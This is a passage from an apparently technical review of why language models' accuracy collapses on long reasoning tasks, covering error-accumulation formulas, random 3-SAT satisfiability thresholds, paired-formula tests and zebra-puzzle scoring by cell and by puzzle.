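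Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and *γ* is the same integral cut off at its second argument. With *α* = 1 and *q* = 2, the formula reduces to something much simpler:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

The noise rate, *r*, determines how far the model gets before its accuracy drops, and the number of error directions, *q*, determines the shape of the drop. If *α* is 1, the width ratio is about 13 for *q* = 1, 3.3 for *q* = 3 and 1.6 for *q* = 14.

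For very long tasks, the main text of *A Model of Errors in Transformers* gives accuracy as proportional to *c*^(−2*αq*). This appears to be a mistake, because expanding the formula gives *c*^(−*αq*), as in the paper's appendix. The special case confirms this. When *c* is large, 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)) is close to 1/(*rc*²), so doubling the length cuts accuracy to a quarter. With the main text's exponent, accuracy would fall to a sixteenth.

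The correct tail is a power law, which eventually falls more slowly than an exponential. The table compares the formulas at multiples of the half-length, using shape parameters typical of the fits (*q* = 3 for Raju and Netrapalli, and a moderately steep curve for Hou and colleagues).

| Formula | ¼ of half-length | ½ | Half-length | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
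| Hou and colleagues | 92% | 81% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| Raju and Netrapalli | 100% | 98% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The threshold formula has the flattest plateau, because in it the model corrects small errors completely. It also predicts a few successes at lengths where the formula with a rising error rate predicts none. That difference could in principle show which formula is better, but distinguishing a 1 percent success rate from zero takes several hundred problems at a single length.

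### How well the threshold formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, usually with 200 problems per length. The eight tasks included reversing a list, adding binary numbers and multiplying 7,869 by a long number. The formula fitted well in almost all cases, although it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

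In several tasks, the prompt contained the complete method. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle, using a rule that gives each move directly from its number. The disks had scrambled labels to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy still dropped as *c* increased. The fitted parameters give half-lengths of about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that small random errors caused the drop, not the collapse of reasoning that the Apple group had suggested.

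The models failed even when they were given the method, which is good evidence that they have trouble with execution. The close fit adds less evidence, because many two-parameter curves have a plateau and a steep drop, and Raju and Netrapalli do not compare theirs with other curves of this kind. The Hanoi result also suggests that accuracy depends on more than length. R1 solved 18 percent of the Apple group's 255-move puzzles, but the curve fitted here would predict about 0.2 percent at that length. The scrambled labels or the unfamiliar rule must have made the same puzzle much harder. The formula can fit this difference with a larger *r*, but it does not predict it.

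The interpretation of *q* is also rather loose. In one task, the model repeatedly multiplies a number by one given digit and adds another, and every result lies between −9 and 9. The fitted *q* is 14 for Flash, 2.8 for R1 and 1.0 for Pro. All three are below the number of possible wrong answers, but it is hard to think of a result that would have contradicted this interpretation. The data do not determine *α* either. It should be ½ if the errors from different tokens partly cancel and 1 if they all point in the same direction, but both values fit equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli chose 1 because it gives smaller values of *q*, which are easier to interpret.

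The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary numbers. Its mistakes followed an erratic pattern, perhaps because it used different methods for different lengths. To check this, Raju and Netrapalli wrote a prompt that never used the word "addition" and made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula. This result supports their explanation, although the fitted number of error directions, *q*, was only 0.56, and a value below one has no obvious meaning.

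They also tested whether stray attention causes the mistakes. If it does, labelling each digit with its position should help the model find the right one. They prompted Flash to multiply by writing each number as a polynomial, in which the hundreds digit, for example, is the coefficient of *x*². Flash's half-length rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt. This fits the theory, but the new prompt also broke the calculation into smaller pieces, which might have helped for other reasons.

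### Error rates within a task

An all-or-nothing score cannot show whether a model gets worse during a long answer or makes more mistakes throughout, so Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy at each step. They begin with the formula for independent mistakes, which gives a model's horizon, the number of steps it can complete at a chosen success rate. For a success rate of one half, raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693. Progress that looks negligible on short tests can therefore make much longer tasks possible. The formula, which they use only as an illustration, assumes that step accuracy is constant and that models never correct themselves. Their experiments contradict the first assumption.

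Each model received a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it was given one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. Almost all the models were near perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn then declined. Even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

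The decline has at least two causes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, presumably because the text had become long, while models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no decline. But the more mistakes the record contained, the worse all the models did, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible way to continue a record full of them.

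Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it cannot explain a steep drop under an all-or-nothing score. That drop depends on how the error rate changes while every step so far is correct. The relevant part of the experiment is therefore the test with an error-free history, where accuracy declined clearly in small models and slightly in large ones over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model could notice a mistake and recover.

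Reasoning models seem less vulnerable. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models did equally well at turn 100 whatever the record contained, possibly because they did not look back at their earlier answers while thinking. *Contextual Drag* (2026) shows that this protection is not general. It tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with a failed attempt at the problem already in the prompt. The models tended to make errors similar to those in the attempt, even when the prompt labelled it as wrong. The effect was smaller in the strongest models.

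How fast accuracy declines also depends on what each step requires. Sinha and colleagues found that models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for a long time, and had trouble only when they also had to keep a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same Qwen3 family could keep a counter that goes up by one each turn, as long as they wrote it down and read it back. It attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the running total requires every time.

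### Procedures of up to 95 steps

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) checked every intermediate result in much the same way. Their prompts spelled out arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with steps such as "S5 = S4 / S2". They tested 15 openly available models on up to 55,000 examples each. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on the shortest procedures to 20 percent on the longest. It also fell by 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the previous step.

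For the ten models that usually showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89 to 28 percent. This isn't evidence of a rising error rate, because a constant rate would produce a similar fall. A model that makes a mistake on 3.9 percent of steps, whatever the length of the procedure, completes on average 89 percent of a five-step procedure before its first mistake and 25 percent of a 95-step one. An average over ten very different models could still hide a rising rate in some of them.

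In their breakdown of the mistakes, simple arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every length, but errors such as using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step rose from 22.5 to 36.3 percent of first errors. Among wrong answers, the share in which the model gave no readable answer rose from 29 to 43 percent. A formula based on slips at each step does not cover a model that stops before the end, so an accuracy curve may combine different kinds of failure.

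### The argument that only a few tokens matter

Other researchers think that independent mistakes make long answers look too unreliable rather than too reliable. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point out that most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from their surroundings. They cite a measurement in which only about 9 percent depended much on distant text. If an answer has *n* tokens, of which *k* are key tokens, the probability that it is correct is

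(1 − *e*_key)^*k* (1 − *e*_other)^(*n*−*k*),

where the error rate for the other tokens is close to zero. What matters then is how *k* grows. If it grows like the logarithm of *n*, accuracy follows a power law. If it grows like √*n*, accuracy falls as a stretched exponential with *γ* = ½, a much gentler curve than those of Hou and colleagues, for which *γ* is above 1. If *k* stops growing, a longer answer is no less reliable.

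Part of Arbuzov and colleagues' evidence is that taking the majority answer from several attempts raised accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems by 17.9 percentage points. They think this could not happen if the error rate were uniform. But independent errors would usually lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer could still win the vote with a uniform error rate. They describe their account as a synthesis and have not fitted it to any accuracy curve.

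*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects measurements that seem to show a slow decline. In one, DeepSeek-R1 still solved more than 10 percent of problems with 130 operations. Independent mistakes at a rate of 1.75 percent per operation would leave about 10 percent solved, although they would supposedly leave almost none. In another, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 82 to 33 percent when its input grew from about 10,000 tokens to over 200,000. That is a slower decline than independent mistakes would produce if every token carried the same risk. But a longer text does not necessarily require more steps, so the result is weak evidence about the error rate per step.

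The two views concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. An essay can still be good with a clumsy word in it. In a sum, however, every digit is a key token, so *k* is as large as *n*. Deduction is somewhere in between. Much of the wording in a written proof is routine, but each inference requires at least one correct decision. The number of key tokens therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the argument gives no reason to expect a gentler decline in accuracy as proofs get longer.

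### From carrying out steps to choosing them

Nearly all the evidence for smooth but steep error growth comes from tasks in which the model is told what to do next, whereas in deduction it has to find the premises that lead towards the answer. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Raju and Netrapalli fitted their formulas to deduction problems, and Raju and Netrapalli limit theirs to tasks in which every step follows a fixed routine and uses a small set of symbols.

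Some of the pattern seems to carry over. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can work out that two things are equivalent from a list of equivalent pairs. One reasoning model's share of wrong answers rose from about 0.04 percent at three steps to 0.78 percent at seven. The study attributes this to errors multiplying along the chain, but a constant risk per step would have raised the share only to about 0.09 percent. Instead, errors roughly doubled on average with each added step. Hou and colleagues describe this kind of growth, although the estimate for three steps here rests on very few mistakes.

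Models also fail when there are no irrelevant premises to mislead them. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) uses small programs in the logic language Prolog, in which the proof needs every rule and fact, and reports failures on simple chains of more than ten steps. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) also constructs problems in which every step is necessary. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy was 58 percent for proofs of up to seven steps and 17 percent for those of 13 or more. So longer proofs are harder even when the text is not longer. But in a separate set of problems, the number of "every" statements predicted mistakes that no measure of depth accounted for, which is a problem for any formula based on length alone.

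The need to choose premises could itself produce a plateau and then a fairly steep drop in accuracy, even if no mistake influenced another. Suppose the risk of picking a wrong premise at each step is proportional to the number of premises, and a proof twice as long comes with twice as many. The error rate per step then grows in proportion to the number of steps, *n*, and the expected number of mistakes grows with *n*². If the mistakes are independent, accuracy is e^(−*vn*²), which is the quadratic law without its first term. Its width ratio is the square root of 21.9, or about 4.7.

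But choosing the wrong rule is a different kind of failure from an arithmetic mistake. A model can apply an irrelevant rule correctly, reach a dead end and go back, which takes time but does not make the answer wrong. It can also stop following the rules altogether. *LogicGraph* (2026) found that models mostly interpreted the problems correctly but drew invalid conclusions or relied on too few premises, and suggests that they invent intermediate results when they cannot find a real proof. When DeepSeek-R1 failed in Rameshkumar and colleagues' graph searches, it had typically overlooked a link that was in the list. Imprecise attention would explain overlooked links quite well but not invented results, and counting right and wrong final answers cannot distinguish between these errors.

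## The claim that the threshold belongs to the problems, as in random satisfiability

The laws for accumulating errors all predict that accuracy keeps falling as a problem gets longer. Adding constraints to random satisfiability problems, by contrast, makes them harder up to a point and easier beyond it. Around that point, the correct answer switches from almost always yes to almost always no. This switch is a true sharp threshold that does not depend on the solver. If collapses in language models came from such thresholds, every solver would encounter them at the same point.

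### Three clauses and eight combinations

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must each decide whether to sing in a concert, under three conditions:

- Ana sings, or Ben sings, or Cleo does not.
- Ana does not sing, or Ben does not, or Cleo does.
- Ana does not sing, or Ben does, or Cleo does not.

Each condition is a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any combination of choices satisfies every clause. Having all three sing satisfies every clause here, because Ana satisfies the first, Cleo the second and Ben the third.

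The singers have eight possible combinations, and each clause rules out exactly one. The first clause fails only if Cleo sings alone. Three clauses therefore leave five satisfying assignments, and it would take eight different clauses to leave none. Problems with three alternatives per clause are called 3-SAT. Deduction is closely related to satisfiability, because a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be satisfied together.

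### A threshold in random formulas

To build a random 3-SAT formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, one picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each of them with probability one half. A clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so the average number of satisfying assignments is

2^*n* (7/8)^*m*.

*The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) uses the fact that the probability that a formula is satisfiable cannot exceed this average. The average shrinks towards zero as *n* grows if the ratio of clauses to variables is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Large formulas above that ratio are therefore almost never satisfiable.

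The actual threshold is lower, at about 4.27. Satisfying assignments tend to come in large groups, so a few formulas with a huge number of them can keep the average high even when most formulas have none. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, the average is about 10^40 satisfying assignments per formula, although almost every formula is unsatisfiable.

In small formulas, the switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is gradual. With three variables, about 90 percent of random formulas are satisfiable at 12 clauses, half at 19 or 20, and 10 percent at 33. Over that range, the ratio of clauses to variables rises from 4 to 11, a factor of about 2.75. As the number of variables grows, the drop occurs over a narrower range of ratios, and its midpoint approaches 4.27.

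Researchers found this pattern by experiment. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported in 1991 that the hardest instances of several problems lie near such transitions. *The Asymptotic Order of the Random k-SAT Threshold* credits much of the interest in random formulas to Selman, Mitchell and Levesque, who tested practical algorithms on them. In 1994, Kirkpatrick and Selman applied finite-size scaling, a method from physics for comparing systems of different sizes, and found that the drop sharpens as the problems grow, as expected of a phase transition.

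### What mathematicians have proved

Chvátal and Reed conjectured in 1992 that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length *k*, and proved it for *k* = 2, where the threshold is exactly one clause per variable. Friedgut proved in 1999 that, for every *k*, the drop in the probability that a random formula is satisfiable becomes arbitrarily narrow as the number of variables grows. His theorem did not rule out that the location of the drop keeps shifting. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, determined the location for all sufficiently long clauses and showed that it agrees with a prediction from statistical physics.

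The remaining cases, including 3-SAT, were open until 2026. Carenini proved that the threshold exists for every clause length, and an internal OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards. The threshold's exact location for 3-SAT is still unproved. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) shows that it is at most 4.26678429403, the value physicists predicted. The best lower bound in the references of *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) is 3.52. The figure of 4.27 therefore rests partly on numerical work and on physicists' methods that mathematicians have not fully justified.

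Gamarnik's account of OpenAI's proof also helps to explain why the switch is abrupt. Suppose someone builds a formula one random clause at a time. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every satisfying assignment. A new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen, each at a value that fails to satisfy the clause. If a share *f* of the variables is frozen, the probability of this is (*f*/2)³, which is one in 8,000 when 10 percent are frozen and about one in 16 when 80 percent are. So a formula cannot stay satisfiable for long once many of its variables are frozen.

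The proof uses this to limit how much the breaking point varies from one formula to another. For 3-SAT, the width of the drop, measured in clauses per variable, shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(−1/6). Under the bound known before 2026, the guaranteed width at 1,000 variables halved only at about 5 × 10^20 variables. It halves at a million under the bound in Carenini (2026), *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, and at 64,000 under the bound in OpenAI's proof. The real width may well shrink faster.

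This threshold also appears with a smoother score, the number of clauses per variable that the best possible assignment leaves unsatisfied. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, proves that for very large formulas this number is zero up to the threshold and positive above it. It rises continuously from zero, so it has a kink at the threshold instead of the jump seen when formulas are scored only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A kink is still a singularity, so the yes-or-no score makes the transition look more dramatic but does not create it.

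### Why the hardest formulas are in the middle

A standard SAT solver gives one variable a value, works out which other values this forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. When there are few clauses, so many assignments work that it rarely has to back up. When there are very many clauses, it reaches contradictions after only a few choices. Near the threshold, it can make a long series of choices before reaching a contradiction. Its running time therefore follows an easy-hard-easy pattern, with a peak close to the satisfiability threshold, but its answers are correct throughout.

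A threshold in the answers does not always make problems hard. In 2-SAT, each clause has only two alternatives. The clause "Ana sings or Ben sings" means that if Ana does not sing, Ben does. A program can follow these implications and check whether any statement both implies its own negation and follows from it. If one does, the formula is unsatisfiable. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula, even at the threshold.

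*Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found similar transitions in sets of ordinary sentences limited to certain kinds. The location and shape of the transitions depended on the kind of sentence, but they always became steeper as the problems grew. So a test of verbal reasoning can contain a threshold that its designers did not intend.

### Language models near the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used random 3-SAT to test whether models reason or rely on statistical cues. They generated formulas with 3 to 10 variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11, and tested models on about 5,000 of them. One format listed the clauses as numbers. Another asked the model to order food for a group so that each person got at least one dish they liked or avoided at least one they disliked. In the search task, the model had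 to give a satisfying assignment or report that none existed. The decision task required only a yes or no answer on whether one existed.

On the search version, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10 percent in the hard region around the threshold. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not change their accuracy in the hard region. DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the main comparison, was more accurate in the hard region than the others were in the easy ones.

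Accuracy recovers at high ratios, even though those formulas are the longest. A ten-variable formula has 43 clauses at a ratio of 4.3 and 110 at a ratio of 11. If prompt length had caused the drop, accuracy should have kept falling. At least in this range of sizes, the drop follows the structure of the problems instead.

Hazra and colleagues infer that the weaker models do not really reason. In their view, heuristics work in the easy regions because the formulas there contain statistical cues. A model can learn, for example, that very long lists of clauses are usually unsatisfiable. These cues are weak near the threshold, so the model has to search. The models other than R1 also did better on satisfiable formulas with many solutions, as one would expect if they were partly guessing, whereas R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions.

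This plausibly explains the high scores at both ends, but the drop in the middle does not prove it. A model that searched correctly but made occasional mistakes would also do worst near the threshold, where the search takes the most steps. Where half the formulas are unsatisfiable, a model that always reported that no solution existed would score 50 percent, so the weaker models, at 10 percent, must often have proposed assignments that did not work.

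The chains of thought are better evidence. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back, while R1 backtracked after contradictions and tried other branches, much as a solver does. R1's failures came from stopping the search early, missing a clause (it considered 47 of 48), or continuing to use a value it had withdrawn. Its answers became longer as the ratio rose and stayed long at high ratios, where a solver's effort falls again, because R1 kept trying new approaches before it answered that a formula was unsatisfiable.

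*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning. Only GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy recovered at high ratios. The formulas in both versions came from the same range of sizes and ratios. The threshold can therefore explain where accuracy starts to fall, but how far it falls and whether it recovers depend on the model.

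All these formulas are tiny, and the drop from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is still gradual at ten variables. The dataset contains unsatisfiable formulas at a ratio of 2.6 and satisfiable ones at 11. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models' accuracy curves sharpen along with the threshold.

### A collapse without any change in the model

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on larger formulas, each with 75 variables. (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed LoCM.) The study generated 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models were right almost every time at 3.5 and wrong almost every time from 5.0 upwards. On an accuracy curve, this looks like a collapse at the satisfiability threshold.

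But most of these models answered "satisfiable" to nearly every formula, whatever the ratio, even as the correct answer changed. Two imaginary models that never read the formula can reproduce the effect. One answers "satisfiable" at random 95 percent of the time, and the other answers "unsatisfiable" 95 percent of the time. If *s* is the share of satisfiable formulas, the first model's accuracy is 0.95*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*). The shares in this table are illustrative.

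| Clauses per variable | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable formulas | 100% | 80% | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the model that favours "satisfiable" | 95% | 77% | 32% | 8% | 5% |
| Accuracy of the model that favours "unsatisfiable" | 5% | 23% | 68% | 92% | 95% |

The first model seems to lose its ability at the threshold and the second seems to gain one, although neither has any ability at any ratio.

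This kind of collapse would even pass physicists' test for a phase transition, which is whether the change sharpens as the system grows. As the number of variables grows, the share of satisfiable formulas drops within a narrower range, and so does the first model's accuracy, because it follows that share. Sharpening with size therefore shows that there is a threshold, but the threshold may belong to the formulas rather than the model.

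Accuracy falls close to zero at the low end of the curve, which shows that the collapse is an artefact. A model that had lost its ability to reason and guessed at random would level off at 50 percent on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy close to zero requires consistently wrong answers, which points to a bias. A model that reasoned perfectly would show the opposite pattern, with a sudden change in its answers at the threshold and no change in its accuracy. GPT-5 came closest to this. It answered "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, but the decline was more gradual than the actual decline in satisfiable problems and came later.

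Other common scores did not solve the problem. Some were undefined at ratios where all the formulas had the same correct answer. Judged by the whole set of scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, ranked in the second tier with the reasoning model o1, probably because it gave both answers fairly often rather than because it reasoned well.

### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

To remove the imbalance, Zhang, Chen and Chen took unsatisfiable formulas at ratios from 3.5 to 4.0, where most formulas are satisfiable, and paired each with a satisfiable version made by one small edit, such as negating a variable, replacing it or deleting a clause. In the example of the three singers, the full set of eight clauses is unsatisfiable, and deleting any one of them leaves exactly one solution. The two formulas in a pair look almost the same, so neither length nor ratio shows which one is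 satisfiable.

The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which the model gets both formulas right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has 50 percent accuracy but an ADR of zero. One that guesses at random on each formula also has 50 percent accuracy, and an ADR of 25 percent.

The tests used 70 pairs at each size, with up to 75 variables for some models. ADR was close to 1 for the smallest formulas and fell as the number of variables grew. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 0.2 by 25 variables, which is worse than tossing a coin, because these models still favoured one answer. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50.

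The share of satisfiable formulas is one half at every size here, so a shift in the correct answers cannot explain this decline, which is a real loss of accuracy with size. Zhang, Chen and Chen describe the decline as smooth, which contradicts their statement that ADR reveals "the exact point at which reasoning collapses". They tested no sizes between 10 and 25 variables, where many of the models lost most of their ability, so the shape of the curve there is unknown.

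GPT-5's score at 50 variables is unreliable because only about 20 percent of its runs finished. If unfinished runs had counted as failures, its ADR could not have exceeded about 0.2, so the score of 0.35 must cover only the finished runs. That would leave at most about 14 of the 70 pairs complete, and those may have been easier than the rest. The timeouts suggest that on most of these formulas GPT-5 ran out of time rather than reaching a wrong answer.

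ADR also falls faster than accuracy, because a model must get both answers right to score. If a model gets each formula right with probability *p*, independently, its ADR is *p*². GPT-5's ADRs of 79 percent at 25 variables and 35 percent at 50 would then correspond to accuracies of about 89 and 59 percent. Without the assumption of independence, an ADR of *a* only implies an accuracy between *a* and (1 + *a*)/2, which is 79 to 90 percent at 25 variables and 35 to 68 percent at 50. The decline is large on either measure, but the steepness of an ADR curve is not directly comparable with that of an accuracy curve.

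### The same threshold in an easier problem

Zhang, Chen and Chen repeated the paired test on 2-SAT, which has a threshold but no region that is hard for a good algorithm. GPT-5 kept a high ADR up to 50 variables, the largest size they tried. The ADR of DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than 10 variables. Hazra and colleagues had also found that R1 was nearly perfect on 2-SAT, with no drop at the threshold, while models without reasoning training did worse there.

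The comparison suggests that strong models struggle because 3-SAT requires search, not simply because it has a threshold. Length may also contribute, since at 50 variables the 3-SAT formulas have 175 to 200 clauses, while a 2-SAT formula at its threshold has 50.

Rewriting the same problem also changed the results. Any 3-SAT formula can be converted into a question about whether a limited number of points in a network can be chosen so that every line touches at least one of them. The answer is yes exactly when the formula is satisfiable. On 25-variable formulas, GPT-5's ADR was 0.79 in the original form but about 0.27 in the network form. The yes-or-no answers and the threshold were the same in both forms, so how well a model does depends on the form in which it receives the problem as well as on the problem's logic.

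### Whether this could explain failures in deduction

Zhang and colleagues' deduction problems, on which accuracy fell as LoCM rose, were not random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables, so there is no particular reason to expect the satisfiability threshold to appear in them. A threshold in the problems should also appear at the same level of complexity for every model, but the critical intervals Zhang and colleagues marked differ from model to model.

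A change in the mix of correct answers is a more realistic concern. Accuracy on their hardest problems was between 33 and 50 percent, so there was nothing as extreme as the fall from near 1 to near 0 in 3-SAT. But suppose a model guesses "true" on half the problems it cannot solve and splits the rest evenly between "false" and "uncertain". On those problems, it would be right half the time if the answers were all true and a quarter of the time if none were. If true answers became rarer as LoCM rose, its accuracy would decline even if it could solve the same share of problems at every level. Ruling this out would require comparing the mix of correct answers with the mix of the model's answers at each level.

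## Whether the drop survives a change of score

If all-or-nothing scoring creates the collapse, partial credit should turn the drop into a gentle slope, or even a flat line if mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step. An answer of true, false or uncertain cannot be partly right, so the best evidence comes from logic grid puzzles (zebra puzzles), where the answer is a table in which some cells can be right and others wrong.

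### Puzzle accuracy and cell accuracy

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 of these puzzles. Each has *N* houses in a row and *M* attributes, such as the resident's name, drink and hobby. Every attribute has *N* values, one for each house, and the clues allow exactly one arrangement. In one puzzle with three houses, the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker, and the milk drinker is not in the second house. Nobody lives to the left of the first house, so the milk drinker is in the third and the cook is in the second.

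A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes has (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements, because the values of each attribute can go into the houses in *N*! orders (*N*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*). That is 216 for three houses with three attributes, and more than 10^17 for six with six. The set has 40 puzzles of each size from 2×2 to 6×6, with the number of houses given first. Lin and colleagues call a puzzle small if it has fewer than a thousand arrangements, medium up to a million, large up to ten billion and extra-large beyond that.

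Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles with every cell right, and cell accuracy is the share of individual cells that are right. A random guess almost never solves a large puzzle, but on average it puts one value of each attribute in the right house. Chance cell accuracy is therefore 1/*N* for a puzzle with *N* houses, and 25 percent over the whole set.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large | All puzzles | All cells |
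|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

The first five columns give puzzle accuracy. The models are older, and LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page now lists a top score of 97.3 percent, but the shape of the decline is still informative.

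Lin and colleagues report cell accuracy only for all sizes together, as is usual. The evaluation tool EvalScope also splits puzzle accuracy by size but gives a single figure for cells. Other puzzle tests report results by difficulty without partial credit. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five normal puzzles but none of the five hard ones for several puzzle types, such as Tents and Keen. It also solved none of the five easy Solo puzzles, although it solved all five at each of the levels just below and above. Its answers to the easy Solo puzzles averaged only about 800 tokens, so a misread rule or a formatting error seems more likely than a lack of ability. A count of solved puzzles cannot distinguish these explanations.

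Even the pooled cell accuracy can be used to estimate the share of cells that models got right in puzzles they failed. The estimate combines the accuracy in each group with the number of cells at each size, because large puzzles have more cells and so count for more. This weighting is the only reason o1 could get a smaller share of cells right than of puzzles. The estimated share is around 40 percent for R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and a little over a quarter for o1. Guessing would give about 20 percent, while a near miss, such as a 20-cell puzzle with two values swapped, would give 90. Most of the puzzles that the strict score counted as failures were therefore not near misses.

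Llama 3.1 8B got only 13.7 percent of cells right, well below chance. Many of its answers must have been missing or in a form the scoring program could not read, so they earned no partial credit.

### Twenty cells and one result

*MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) gives both scores for particular puzzle sizes, which allows a direct test of independence. Bruun and Smart wrote new puzzles with the same structure, but about Danish open sandwiches instead of houses. They added five irrelevant clues to each and gave models 100 puzzles per size. On puzzles with four sandwiches and five attributes, o3-mini solved 42 percent and got 66 percent of the cells right (the paper's discussion says 70 percent, which would not change the conclusion). On house puzzles of the same size, it solved 33 percent in Danish and 40 percent in English, with almost the same cell accuracy.

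If the model had an independent 66 percent chance of getting each of the 20 cells right, it would solve 0.66^20 of the puzzles, or about one in 4,000. To solve 42 percent of the puzzles with independent errors, it would have to get about 96 percent of the cells right.

Cells are not quite independent, even for a model that guesses, because every value appears exactly once. A model that gives one value to the wrong sandwich must also misplace another value of the same attribute. A more generous calculation treats each attribute as either entirely right or entirely wrong.

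| Model and puzzle size | Cells right | Solved if cells are independent | Solved if attributes are independent | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 2×3 | 70% | 12% | 34% | 36% |
| o3-mini, 5×3 | 80% | 4% | 51% | 73% |
| o3-mini, 4×5 | 66% | 0.02% | 13% | 42% |

With only two sandwiches, an attribute must be either all right or all wrong, and GPT-4o mini's result is close to what independent attributes predict. For o3-mini, even the generous calculation gives a figure well below the actual result. Its errors cluster in the same puzzles, so it tends to get all of a puzzle's attributes right or many of them wrong.

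The spread of the scores supports this. If the cells were independent, cell accuracy on single 4×5 puzzles would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Bruun and Smart report 0.4, and the largest value possible with a mean of 0.66 is 0.47. Some of that spread comes from timeouts, which they counted as wrong. Grouping the attributes correctly but putting the sandwiches in the wrong order could also make every cell wrong, but they found that o3-mini rarely did this.

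But clustering can occur without a phase transition. *Logic.py* (2025) used a language model to translate the clues into a program and a constraint solver to do the deduction. The system solved 91.4 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles and got 93 percent of the cells right. The two scores are nearly the same because one badly translated clue can make the whole table wrong, even though the solver makes no deduction errors at any puzzle size.

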